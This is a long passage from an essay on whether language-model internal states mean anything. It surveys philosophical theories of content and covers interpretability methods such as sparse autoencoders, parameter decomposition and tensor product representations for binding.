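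The remaining objection is that reference and intent are missing, but one can exist without the other. Some cells in the brain's visual cortex respond to edges, and many philosophers think their activity is about edges, although the cells have no intent to communicate. The claim that a network's state means "dog" likewise requires reference but not intent. Intent matters for whether a chatbot's replies are genuine assertions. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence on that question inconclusive, because it is unclear whether chatbots have goals stable enough to count as intentions.

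The word "parrot" also suggests copying. Millière and Buckner accept that language models memorise some passages word for word, but they cite evidence that models also produce text that was not in their training data. They use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that, because a model's initial training rewards it for predicting tokens, that is all it does. The inference leaves out later stages of training and treats the goal that shaped a system as a full description of how it works. Rejecting it weakens one argument for calling models parrots, but doesn't show that any of their states refer to anything.

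### What a state is for

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but biologists say that their function is to pump, because pumping helped past animals survive and so explains why there are still hearts. Teleosemantics, a theory that Ruth Millikan did much to develop, explains meaning in the same way. A state means "dog" if its function is to track dogs, meaning that tracking dogs made the state useful in the past and explains why the system still has it. The horse on a dark night then causes an error, because it triggers a state whose function is to track dogs.

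A state can have a function that it usually fails to perform. As Coelho Mollo and Millière note, a predator detector may be worth having even if it gives many false alarms, because one missed predator could be fatal. Suppose a predator is nearby 1 per cent of the time, and the detector always responds when one is nearby but also responds 19 per cent of the time when none is. About 19 out of 20 alarms are false, and the detector carries only about 0.02 bits about predators. On the teleosemantic view, it can still mean "predator". Noise may therefore destroy most of the information a state carries without changing its meaning.

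Millikan's examples mostly concern evolution, which has not acted on language models. Nicholas Shea's version of the theory also counts learning from feedback and helping a system to persist as sources of function. Williams explains it with Shea's example of a frog that snaps at small black things flying past. The frog keeps this habit because such things have usually been flies, and flies are food. It therefore makes a mistake when it catches a small black thing that isn't food, even though it responded as it always does. Wu doubts that theories of this kind explain how content first arises, because a state can gain the function of tracking something only in a system already organised to use it. This is less of a problem for an artificial network, whose designers supplied much of that organisation.

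The appeal to history has the strange consequence that two models with identical weights can differ in what their states mean. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing an exact duplicate of a person. Similarly, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a language model whose random starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained model. The two models would give the same probabilities for every input, but Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the untrained model's states would not be about anything until it began to learn. If they are right, examining a network's weights and activations alone can never settle what its states mean.

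For an ordinary language model, the question becomes what its training selected for. Williams asks what would happen if Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it. A model that had not been retrained would still answer "Warsaw". If it had been trained only to predict text, that answer would still be a success, because most people would still write "Warsaw". If later training had rewarded it for true answers, the same answer would now be a mistake, even if the model computed it in the same way as one trained only to predict text.

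### Content without a body

Coelho Mollo and Millière posted their paper in 2023 and published the final version in February 2026. They start from a problem that Stevan Harnad raised in 1990 about older AI programs, which manipulated symbols according to rules. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary can look up one unknown word after another and never learn what any of them refers to. A language model computes with vectors instead of symbols, but seems to have the same problem.

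A common suggestion for giving a model's states meaning is to add a camera or a robot's body. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that linking the word "dog" to a picture of a dog only links one representation to another, and does not explain how the picture comes to be about dogs. They conclude that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for meaning. On their account, a state needs a causal link through which it carries information about the world, and a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information.

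Coelho Mollo and Millière think that other people give language models a causal link to the things words refer to. Few people have ever been near enriched uranium, but their thoughts about it still refer to it because they come from a chain of testimony that leads back to it. Text written by people who live among dogs could connect a model to dogs in the same way. Williams is more cautious, because people often write about absent or fictional things, or write things that are false, so where a word appears is only loosely related to where the thing is present. A person who reads about uranium has also handled other metals, while a text-only model depends on other people for all its contact with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this a substantial difference between models and living things, but they don't think it rules out reference.

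Their main argument for the history of selection concerns the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. People mark the better of two answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make similar answers more likely. If accuracy is one of the criteria, internal states that track the relevant facts survive this process because they help produce true answers. A chatbot that sometimes gets facts wrong can still have such states, just as the frog's mistakes don't show that its states are about nothing.

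The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that a fairly minor stage of training should make the difference between meaning and no meaning, when models are already impressive before that stage. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that how impressive a system is doesn't determine whether its states have content, since simple animals have states with content and a complex system could produce impressive output without any.

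Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough. There are many more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences. The clearest example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Goldstein and Levinstein report that probes could decode from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent, and altering this internal record changed the predicted moves to match. But Othello has explicit rules and a fixed set of squares and pieces, while most text is about far messier things, so Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this argument to work only in limited areas.

 

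Wolfgang Stegemann, commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog summary of their paper, objects that meaning enters a model from outside, through the people who write its training text, set its goals and interpret its output. This could undermine the argument from later training. In the Poland example, raters who had not heard about the move to Kraków would reward the answer "Warsaw". Training might therefore have selected states that track what raters believe rather than what is true, which is the disjunction problem again. One reply is that children also learn from teachers who make mistakes, and nobody concludes that a child's word "daffodil" means "whatever my teacher calls a daffodil". This reply works well where raters are usually right, but where they often cannot tell whether an answer is true, the states that survived may be those that make an answer sound convincing.

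Another worry is that the theory attributes meaning to too many systems. Wojciech Kryszak, in another comment on the same post, asks how a language model differs from an industrial controller, whose internal states also exist because they guide it successfully. The theory may well imply that the controller's states have some simple content. But a concept is something a system uses to think about a kind of thing, and that requires more than one state with content.

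Coelho Mollo and Millière warn that even if a model's states have content, that content may be "alien". Training might have selected a state for tracking something that no human word describes but that helps to predict text about dogs, wolves and loyal friends. A researcher who labelled this state "dog" would be right that it has meaning but wrong about what it means.

### Matching the structure of the world

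A city map is useful because the distances on it match the distances between places. Some philosophers think internal states can represent things in a similar way, through relations among the states that match relations among the things. Williams gives the example of place cells in a rat's brain, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular spot. Cells for neighbouring spots have strong connections, and the rat may use this pattern to plan a route. On this view, mistaking a horse for a dog is an error like putting a pin in the wrong place on a map.

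In language models, many similarities and differences between patterns of activation match those between things in the world. In one experiment that Williams describes, the patterns for colour words such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive" partly matched the colours themselves in this way. But such matches are easy to find. Distances in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, and nobody would say that the frog represents asteroids.

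Williams therefore requires the system to exploit the match between its internal relations and the outside structure. Its processing must respond to those relations, and its success must depend on how well they match. If neurons differed slightly in colour, their colours might match something in the world, but this would be irrelevant because nothing in the brain responds to their colour.

A text-only model may pass the test by matching patterns of words rather than the structure of the colours. People use colour words in patterns that partly reflect the colours, so the model's match with the colours could be a side effect. Williams proposes an experiment to distinguish these possibilities. "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", so researchers could adjust a model's activations to fit either the true capitals or the common word pairs, and see which adjustment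 improves its performance more. Until someone runs such comparisons, this account leaves open whether a language model represents the world or only the words.

### Meaning from a place among other concepts

On conceptual-role theories, a term's meaning depends on the inferences people make with it. Someone who knows that they can infer A from "A and B", and "A and B" from A and B together, seems to know everything about the meaning of "and". Similarly, the concept of a dog would be the one that leads from "it's a dog" to "it's an animal" and "it can bark". Classifying a horse as a dog on a dark night is an error because the system then predicts barking, and would withdraw "dog" given a closer view.

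This theory is the most favourable to language models, since text is full of inferences. It also fits Piantadosi and colleagues' view that a vector gets its meaning from its role in a larger computation. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept the theory for words such as "and", but think it explains very few others, because most words also have to refer to something.

The relations between the words "left" and "right" don't determine which direction either word refers to. The words are opposites, and if A is to the left of B, then B is to the right of A. These relations would all still hold if the two words were swapped throughout. Facts about which hand most people write with would help only someone who already knows what some of the other words in those facts refer to.

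The theory also has difficulty saying how much of a concept's role counts toward its meaning. If every inference matters, people who believe that arthritis can occur in muscles don't share a concept of arthritis with their doctors, and a network would acquire a new concept of a dog every time it learned something about dogs. If only some inferences matter, the theory needs a principled way to choose them.

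*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) combines conceptual roles with reference. It proposes that people's use of words to refer to things leaves traces in how the words relate to one another, and that training can turn these traces into stable numerical relations inside a model. On this view, if a model's states refer to anything, they come to do so through this process. The proposal explains how relations among words could carry information about the world, but it still needs something like teleosemantics to explain what would make a model's state wrong.

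Rather than choose a theory, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the main condition of each, since their states carry information, affect behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, match the structure of what they represent, and result from selection. This is good evidence that a language model's states can have content whichever theory is right. But the evidence comes from different models and subjects, including Othello, colours and directions, so it doesn't show that a particular model has a state that means "dog".

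### Content as a useful description

Frances Egan rejects these theories' shared assumption that a state has one true content. As Wu describes her view, attributions of content are part of the theorist's apparatus and don't describe a property the state has by itself. Someone designing a dog door might describe the state as "dog" and count it as mistaken when the horse causes it, while a biologist studying night vision might describe the same state as "large animal" and count it as correct. On this view, each description is useful for its purpose, and no further fact determines which is right.

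The online discussion *misrepresentation as a barrier for interp* includes a similar suggestion for AI research, that the concepts of "horse" and "either horse or a cow-at-night" differ only in the predictions they support. On this approach, a researcher can say that a network's state means "dog" if that helps predict what the network will do. The disjunction problem then no longer needs a deep solution, but the claim about meaning becomes much weaker. Wu adds that a deflationary theory still has to explain why this kind of description suits some physical systems and not others.

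Others doubt that the description is useful. In *Intro to the Symposium*, Sprevak and Fallon report John Krakauer and William Ramsey's argument that scientists can often explain just as much by calling a state a "causal mediator", meaning that it comes between an input and a response and affects the response. Michael Kirchhoff, introducing the book *The Idealized Mind*, goes further and compares models of mental representation to the ideal gases of physics, which do not exist.

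Nina Poth and Annika Schuster, whose paper Sprevak and Fallon summarise, argue that AI researchers use a different notion of representation from the one in cognitive science or the philosophy of scientific models. They say the notions differ in what gives a representation its content, whether it can misrepresent, and how it is used. Landau and Keren also note that in machine learning a representation is usually just an internal encoding of data that helps a model do its task. How useful such an encoding is does not depend on its being true or false.

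If Poth and Schuster are right, a paper showing that a network "represents" dogs in the engineering sense has not shown that any of the network's states mean "dog". Some of them may, but the argument for that has to rest on one of the theories of content, not on the word "representation" that both fields use.

### A network with one unit per concept

None of the main objections depends on distributed encoding. Harnad originally raised his problem for programs that had a separate symbol for each concept, which distributed networks supposedly lack. Coelho Mollo and Millière write that using vectors instead of symbols "seems to make no difference" to the problem. A network with a single unit for dogs would still face the disjunction problem if a horse seen on a dark night activated that unit. An octopus with one neuron reserved for the coconut signal would be no closer to knowing about coconuts.

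On the structural theory, distribution may be an advantage. If each concept has its own unit and only one unit is on at a time, any two patterns are equally far apart, so the pattern for "dog" is no closer to the one for "wolf" than to the one for "teapot". A distributed code can give similar things similar patterns. But a less distributed code can also match a structure through the connections between its units. Each place cell, for example, responds mainly to one spot, but the connections between place cells can mirror the layout of a place.

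Distribution creates new cases of the disjunction problem. In the pentagon of five features, a picture of a dog in the rain produced a faint reading for a violin. If a direction meant whatever it carried information about, the violin direction would mean "violin, or dog in the rain". On the teleosemantic view it means "violin", because training rewarded the network for reconstructing violins, and the reading for the wet dog is an error. This is the same solution as for the horse, but such cases may be far more common in a network in superposition.

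Large networks also make it harder to gather evidence about content. Landau and Keren cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible accidental correlations between activations and properties of the world grows with the size of a model. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the reported similarities between models disappeared. A researcher who searches thousands of activations for something that tracks dogs is therefore likely to find several candidates, some of which track dogs only by accident.

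## Can a single concept be isolated in a network?

If several states in a network all seem to track dogs, the identity claim holds only if there is a fact about which of them, if any, is the concept. Researchers now look for such a fact in two main ways, by splitting a layer's activations into a sum of separate items or by splitting the weights. Both methods produce things that look like concepts, so the test is whether the results depend on the network or on the researchers' choices.

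### Rewriting activations as a short list

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. If a layer uses superposition to store many features in fewer dimensions, the autoencoder has to work back from the activations to the features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe its two steps. An encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a list of strengths *f*, and a decoder uses the list to rebuild *x* as closely as it can:

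f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The list is usually much longer than *x*. Each entry is the strength of one item in a learned dictionary, and the matching column of D is that item's direction. The decoder therefore adds up directions, as the linear representation hypothesis says the network itself does. In the simplest version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on each item in proportion to its strength, scaled by λ. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of items for every input, and none of them would have to correspond to anything in particular. In a common variant, the encoder instead keeps a fixed number of the largest strengths, often between 32 and 150, and sets the rest to zero.

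Nothing in this training refers to dogs or any other concept. After training, researchers work out what an item tracks by looking at the inputs that activate it most or by having a language model describe what those inputs share.

By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers had extracted features in this way from models with billions of parameters. Some features respond to particular chemical elements, and others respond to base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. Public dictionaries of features exist for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The features are often easier to describe than single neurons. A defender of the identity claim can now point to a specific direction, which nobody could do in the dispute over the network with 16 propositions.

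### Blue squares and Einstein

Leask and colleagues ask whether these dictionary items are the network's basic units. They call a set of units "canonical" if it is unique, complete and atomic (none of its units can be divided into smaller ones). To test this, they compared eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 items.

Earlier work had found that items split as the dictionary grows. For example, one item for base64 text became three in a larger dictionary, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. This could be harmless, like learning the names of breeds after learning "dog". Leask and colleagues moved items one at a time from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some made the reconstruction worse because the smaller dictionary already covered the same information, while others improved it by adding information the smaller dictionary lacked.

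They also found items in larger dictionaries that seemed to combine several items from smaller ones. They give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six items, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square".

The penalty on strength explains why. Suppose "blue" and "square" have directions of length 1 at right angles, both have a strength of 1, and λ is 0.1. The penalty for using the two items is 0.2. A single "blue square" item pointing halfway between them needs a strength of 1.41 to produce the same activations, so its penalty is 0.14. Adding the combined item therefore lowers the penalty even if the network treats colour and shape separately. The dictionaries with separate and combined items correspond to Thorpe's semi-local and local codes, but here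 the researcher selects between them by choosing the dictionary size, and the network's own code stays the same.

Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder on the directions of items in large dictionaries to see whether the items have parts. An item for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Those three would fit Max Planck equally well, so at best they approximate the item's direction, and they don't define Einstein.

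The identity claim can still hold even though items have parts, because a complex concept may still be identifiable. Xiong, for example, proposes that "bird" is a region with several boundaries. A more serious problem is that the dictionary isn't unique. If one dictionary contains "blue" and another contains "blue square", and both reconstruct the activations well, we can't tell from the reconstruction which of them the network has. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing whichever dictionary size suits the task, and are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

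A related fault, called absorption, especially affects general concepts. Barez and colleagues describe an item that responds to words starting with S but fails to activate on "short", because a separate item for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. In the same way, a "dog" item might fail to activate on "poodle", leaving no item that responds to all dogs even if the network itself grouped them together.

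### Different starting points

An autoencoder begins training with random weights, which affect the items it finds. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the items recur when researchers repeat the training with a different random seed. Frequent and clear items tend to be stable, while rare or specialised ones vary widely. An item for dogs would therefore be more likely to recur than one for an unusual breed. Broader groups of related items may also be more stable than the individual items.

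Some of this instability may come from imperfect training, but it also has a mathematical cause. Suppose the activations are sums of a few true features. An autoencoder can reliably recover those features if their directions are close enough to perpendicular. When the directions overlap heavily, different combinations of features can produce the same activations.

In the pentagon of five features, for example, an autoencoder would wrongly encode a dog in the rain as a faint violin. Both encodings reconstruct the activations perfectly, but if λ is 0.1, the sparsity penalty is 0.2 for the dog and the rain together and only about 0.06 for the violin.

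Barez and colleagues describe a recent remedy, which is to train the language model together with the autoencoder while keeping the dictionary's directions at right angles. Each activation vector then has only one description in terms of the dictionary. This shows that one can build a network with identifiable features, but because the procedure changes the model, it does not reveal which features an ordinary model had beforehand.

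### Networks that have learned nothing

Even a stable item that is easy to describe may have little to do with what the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. As a further control, they gave the trained models a fresh random vector each time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent code.

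One study sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature from examples of text that activated it. Each explanation was scored on how well it helped the language model judge whether the tokens marked in new examples were the ones that activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap was wider in the smaller models.

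A network with random weights has learned no concepts, so these scores alone are not evidence of learned concepts. The word "dog" still enters a random network as the same vector every time, and some trace of it survives the random processing. An autoencoder can recover that trace, and "responds to the word *dog*" is then an accurate explanation. Goldfeld and colleagues' work on noiseless networks had already implied that random weights can preserve all the information in the input.

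Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks in how widely each item's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if the items there track something more abstract than single words. In random networks, items mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. So an item that responds to "dog", "puppy" and "hound" is much better evidence of a learned concept than one that responds only to "dog". Other researchers found that autoencoders recovered far more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones.

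Criticism of sparse autoencoders has continued. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares them with random baselines, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that their features have hidden redundancy and that some hide several meanings.

### Concepts as sets of examples

Researchers may have been looking for the wrong kind of match between concepts and units in a network. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a set of examples, because in practice researchers interpret a unit by the examples that activate it. For the concept "dog", the question is then whether the set of dogs matches the set of inputs that activate one unit, or several units at once.

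Zhang and colleagues prove when a match is possible for a standard autoencoder. Suppose dogs vary only in size, so they can be placed along a line. One item can separate large dogs from the rest with a single threshold. No single item can pick out medium-sized dogs, because the others lie on both sides, but two items can do it together if one responds to dogs above a minimum size and the other to dogs below a maximum size. No combination of items that must all be active can pick out the very small and very large dogs while leaving out those in between. Some concepts therefore have no matching item or combination, however large the dictionary.

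Matching concepts to items can also give different results depending on which you start from. In one of Zhang and colleagues' illustrations, three items respond to every tiger, but one also responds to cars. Searching for tigers turns up that item, even though the concept it matches is "tiger or car". They add that an item with several meanings in human terms may have a single coherent one that people have no word for.

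A dictionary of 10,000 items has almost 50 million pairs, so allowing combinations raises the risk of an accidental match and makes any match less impressive.

### Shared weights, separate jobs

If a concept is a real part of the network, some of the weights might correspond to it. Ramsey and colleagues thought there was little hope of finding such a set of weights, because each weight contributes to so many answers.

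A matrix with four weights shows that this does not follow. It maps two input activations to two outputs. Suppose the network uses it for only two inputs, (1, 1) for a dog and (1, −1) for a violin.

| | First row | Second row | Output for a dog | Output for a violin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole matrix | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | (4, 4) | (2, −2) |
| Piece P | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | (4, 4) | (0, 0) |
| Piece Q | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | (0, 0) | (2, −2) |

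P and Q add up to the whole matrix, and both contribute to all four weights, so no weight is used only for dogs. Yet one could delete Q without changing how the network handles dogs, or delete P without changing how it handles violins. Each piece is a rank-one matrix, meaning that it measures its input along one direction and writes the result along another.

One could also split the same matrix into its first and second rows, but the network would then need both pieces for dogs and both for violins. The split into P and Q is better because each input needs only one piece.

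Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, apply this idea to a whole language model. They call their method adversarial parameter decomposition. It writes every weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one pieces, plus a remainder that training keeps small:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + … + remainder

Each *v* is the direction a piece reads, and each *u* is the direction it writes. The method can separate computations in superposition because it allows more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns.

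A second network then estimates how much the model needs each piece at each token. This estimate, *g*, ranges from 0 for a piece the model can do without to 1 for a piece it needs in full. Training penalises high values of *g* to minimise the number of pieces counted as needed. A further penalty on pieces that the model needs often encourages the method to separate unrelated jobs that share a piece.

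### Removal in any combination

The hardest requirement concerns the pieces that the model supposedly does not need. Bushnaq and colleagues multiply each piece by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where *r* can be any number from 0 to 1. If *g* is 1, the piece stays whole whatever *r* is. If *g* is 0, *r* can remove the piece, keep it, or keep part of it. The model's predictions should stay nearly the same for every combination of values of *r*.

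Removing all the unneeded pieces at once would be a weaker test. Suppose two pieces push the output in opposite directions and cancel out. Deleting both leaves the output unchanged, but deleting either one alone changes it, so both count as needed under the stricter test.

The strict test also rules out pieces that merely form a lookup table. For each sentence in the training data, one could invent a piece that gives the right output for that sentence and declare it unneeded everywhere else. The model's predictions would be perfect with only the needed piece switched on, but the pieces wouldn't explain how the network works. In the strict test, pieces invented for other sentences may also be on, and they would spoil the output.

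*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced an earlier version of the method, which chose the values of *r* at random because nobody can try every combination. It correctly recovered the mechanisms of several toy networks whose workings were already known, including one with superposition. In language models, however, random choices rarely include the most damaging combinations. The 2026 method therefore adds an adversary, an algorithm that searches for the values of *r* that do the most harm, while the pieces are adjusted to withstand them. The adversary must use the same values across a whole batch of texts, so that it finds systematic faults rather than quirks of a single sentence.

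### About 200 pieces at a time

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They started with 38,912 pieces divided among 24 weight matrices. By the end of training, 9,972 were live, meaning that the model needed them at least occasionally. It needed about 205 of these, or 2.1 per cent, at any one token.

The number of live pieces hardly depended on how many the researchers made available. In a separate comparison with a different threshold for counting a piece as live, the method used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces whether it had half the original capacity or four times as much. By contrast, transcoders, which are similar to autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input, used almost every piece they had. The number of live pieces the method finds therefore seems to reflect the network more than the researchers' choice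 of capacity.

The pieces can span the network's visible divisions. A language model's attention layers move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and each layer has several "heads" that work in parallel. Query and key weights together determine which earlier tokens a head draws on. In the layer that Bushnaq and colleagues studied most closely, every query and key piece was spread over more than one head. One query piece, for example, helps draw information from the most recent tokens. When they removed it, attention to those tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing other query pieces had no such effect. This function is therefore distributed across heads but can still be separated from the network's other functions.

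Other pieces respond to the word "it", to opening brackets, or to forms of the verb "to be". To predict the word after "lost" in "The princess lost her crown", the model uses a chain of pieces that carries information about the princess's gender from "princess" to "lost". Removing the last piece in the chain changed the model's top prediction from "her" to "his".

The same sentence shows how easy it is to underestimate what a network uses. With only six pieces switched on, the model gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the complete model's 0.586. But when the adversary could restore any of the other pieces, the probability fell below 0.0005. An account that partly withstood the adversary needed 150 pieces. The six are enough to produce "her", but they leave out everything that suppresses competing predictions.

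### How complete and stable the pieces are

Bushnaq and colleagues compare the decomposed model with the original at earlier stages of its training. When all the pieces are on and only the remainder is missing, the decomposed model predicts as well as the original did after 82 per cent of its training. Removing unneeded pieces at random lowers this to 27 per cent, and the other ways of removing them lower it to between 8 and 12 per cent. These figures overstate the loss, because later training brings only small improvements. The geometric mean probability of the correct next token falls from about 6.7 per cent in the original model to 4.9 per cent in the worst case. For comparison, when an autoencoder with 16 million items replaced a single layer of GPT-4, the resulting predictions were as good as those after 10 per cent of GPT-4's training.

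The adversary exposes a more serious weakness. Bushnaq and colleagues measure the difference between the two models' predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after the adversary had taken 20 steps to improve its choice of removals, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40.2 after 320, when the predictions had almost nothing in common. Removing certain combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces can therefore change the predictions a great deal.

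It is an open question how well a good decomposition should hold up when an adversary chooses which pieces to remove. In a network with superposition, inactive pieces add small amounts of interference that usually cancel out. A sufficiently thorough adversary could keep only the interference that pushes in one direction, which would make even a correct decomposition fail. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring robustness only to removals that someone might actually want to make, but they have no precise standard.

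The pieces also vary with the random seed, more than their number does. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the method twice and matched each piece to its closest counterpart, the average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the directions the pieces write to and 0.52 for those they read from, up from about 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained in the usual way matched more closely, at 0.81.

This instability weakens one comparison that favours the method. Only 2.7 per cent of the pieces in the smallest decomposition had more than one match in the largest, whereas 57 per cent of the items in a small transcoder did. Bushnaq and colleagues take this as evidence that their pieces do not split. But a match required a similarity above 0.5, and pieces from different runs often fall short of that, so the low figure may partly reflect pieces that had no match at all. The steady count is better evidence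 against splitting.

### Separable mechanisms and concepts

These results undermine the argument that nothing in distributed weights can be discrete. The four-weight matrix shows that dispositions can share weights and still be separable, which Ramsey and colleagues had ruled out, and the language model shows that a real network's weights can be separated in roughly this way. There can be a fact about whether a piece contributed to a prediction even if that piece has no weights of its own. But the case is incomplete, because the pieces reproduce the model imperfectly and a different set of pieces might do the same.

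The pieces are not necessarily concepts. A piece that responds to the word "it" groups tokens together, but a concept must also help the network deal with the kind of thing it groups. The chain that carries femaleness from "princess" to "her" comes closer, since it uses information about princesses to determine the pronoun that follows. But one piece of that chain responds to women's names and also to unrelated contexts, perhaps mainly scientific ones. That piece may have two functions, or a single function that people have no word for.

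Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, found a similar limit. They decomposed GPT-2 Small using only two sentences, which said that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and Tiger Woods plays golf. Of the 96 active pieces, one responded only to "Woods" and two only to parts of Bryant's name. Suppressing these made the model much less likely to name the right sport, with little effect on the other athlete. But when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, the model still answered "Tiger Woods". The suppressed piece was a link from a name to a sport. The concept of golf would have to be something that many such links share, because other thoughts about golf must be able to use it too.

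A concept in this sense might be a group of pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues have a method for grouping pieces that tend to be necessary together, but they rarely used it because most pieces made sense individually. They also left out the weights that turn tokens into vectors at the start and vectors back into tokens at the end, which make up about 39 million of the model's 67 million parameters. Each token has its own row of 768 of these weights. The row for "dog" is a local code for the word rather than the concept, since "puppy" and "hound" have their own rows.

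### What would settle the matter

For a concept such as "dog", the most convincing result would be a single item or group that several independent runs, with different seeds and capacities, recover and that random networks lack. Barez and colleagues list three further tests. Removing the item should remove the concept from the model's responses, activating it alone should produce the matching behaviour, and it should not affect other concepts. The golf example suggests that the removal test should cover many uses of the concept, since a single fact can disappear while the rest remains. No method has yet passed all these tests for an everyday concept in a language model.

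Disagreement between two runs would be harder to interpret, because the training may have been poor or the runs may represent the same thing with different directions. For example, any two perpendicular directions in the plane of a circle can serve as its coordinate axes. If two runs found different pairs, the cosine similarity between their directions might be low even though both had found the circle. Researchers would therefore need to compare what groups of items do together, as well as their individual directions.

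Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network has one correct decomposition. They think there may be a range of equally faithful ones, because networks learn well partly by having many good solutions available. If all these decompositions contained the same group for dogs, however they divided it internally, the identity claim would hold for that group. If some kept the group together while others scattered its contents among unrelated groups, there would be no fact about which part of the network is the concept.

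## Do distributed concepts combine like the words of a sentence?

Even if a network had a reliable pattern for cats and another for dogs, it would still have to represent which animal is chasing which to understand English. Adding up the patterns for the words would lose this information. If "cats" is (1, 2), "chase" is (2, 0) and "dogs" is (4, 1), then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both add up to (7, 3).

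Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem, because the network has to tie each item to its place. It also arises in arithmetic and logic. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that 4 − 7 differs from 7 − 4, and "if P, then Q" from "if Q, then P". Separate directions for cats-as-subject and cats-as-object would have the same drawbacks as Fodor and Pylyshyn's John-as-agent and John-as-patient.

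### Multiplying words by positions

Smolensky's solution, published in 1990, is to multiply vectors before adding them. In his tensor product representations, items are called fillers, positions are called roles, and each has a vector. This example leaves out the verb for now and uses (1, 0) for the subject role and (1, 1) for the object role. Binding a filler to a role means multiplying each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's vector. The result is a grid with two rows, which the table shows one after the other.

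| | Cats chase dogs | Dogs chase cats |
|---|---|---|
| Subject, bound to its role | (1, 0), (2, 0) | (4, 0), (1, 0) |
| Object, bound to its role | (4, 4), (1, 1) | (1, 1), (2, 2) |
| Sum | (5, 4), (3, 1) | (5, 1), (3, 2) |

The two sentences now have different codes. The subject can be recovered with the vector (1, −1), because its dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. Multiplying the two rows for "cats chase dogs" by this vector gives 5 − 4 = 1 and 3 − 1 = 2, which is the vector for cats. The same calculation for the other sentence gives 4 and 1, which is the vector for dogs. The matching vector for the object role is (0, 1). *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Enyan and McCoy, 2026) calls this way of recovering a word unbinding.

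Unbinding is exact if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Two dimensions have room for only two such roles. If the verb has the role (2, 1), which is the sum of the subject and object roles, then unbinding the subject of "cats chase dogs" returns "cats" plus "chase". Superposition causes the same kind of interference between features. McCoy and colleagues note that unbinding can still be highly accurate when the roles are not fully independent.

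The grids soon become large. Fillers and roles of 20 numbers each produce grids of 400. McCoy and colleagues therefore allow a further step that compresses, stretches and rotates the result:

code = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Each *f* is a filler, each *r* is its role, and ⊗ is the multiplication shown in the table. After this step, a person looking at the numbers might see no structure in them.

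### Replacing a network's code with an equation

Smolensky described how to build such a code. McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, asked whether ordinary networks learn one without being designed to. Using a method called DISCOVER, they try to replace the network's code with one computed from the equation.

They illustrate it with a small network that learned to reverse lists of up to six letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. The network's encoder half converts the list into a single vector, and its decoder half produces the answer from that vector alone. The researchers first guess what the roles are. DISCOVER then learns vectors for the letters and roles, along with W and b, to bring the equation's output as close as possible to the encoder's. Finally, the researchers feed the equation's output to the decoder and count how often the whole answer is still correct.

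When each role combined a letter's position from the left with its position from the right, at least 99.98 per cent of the answers were correct in all ten copies of the network. The equation did poorly when all letters shared one role, which amounts to simple addition. Across four network designs and three tasks, the lowest average accuracy with the two-sided roles was 97.3 per cent.

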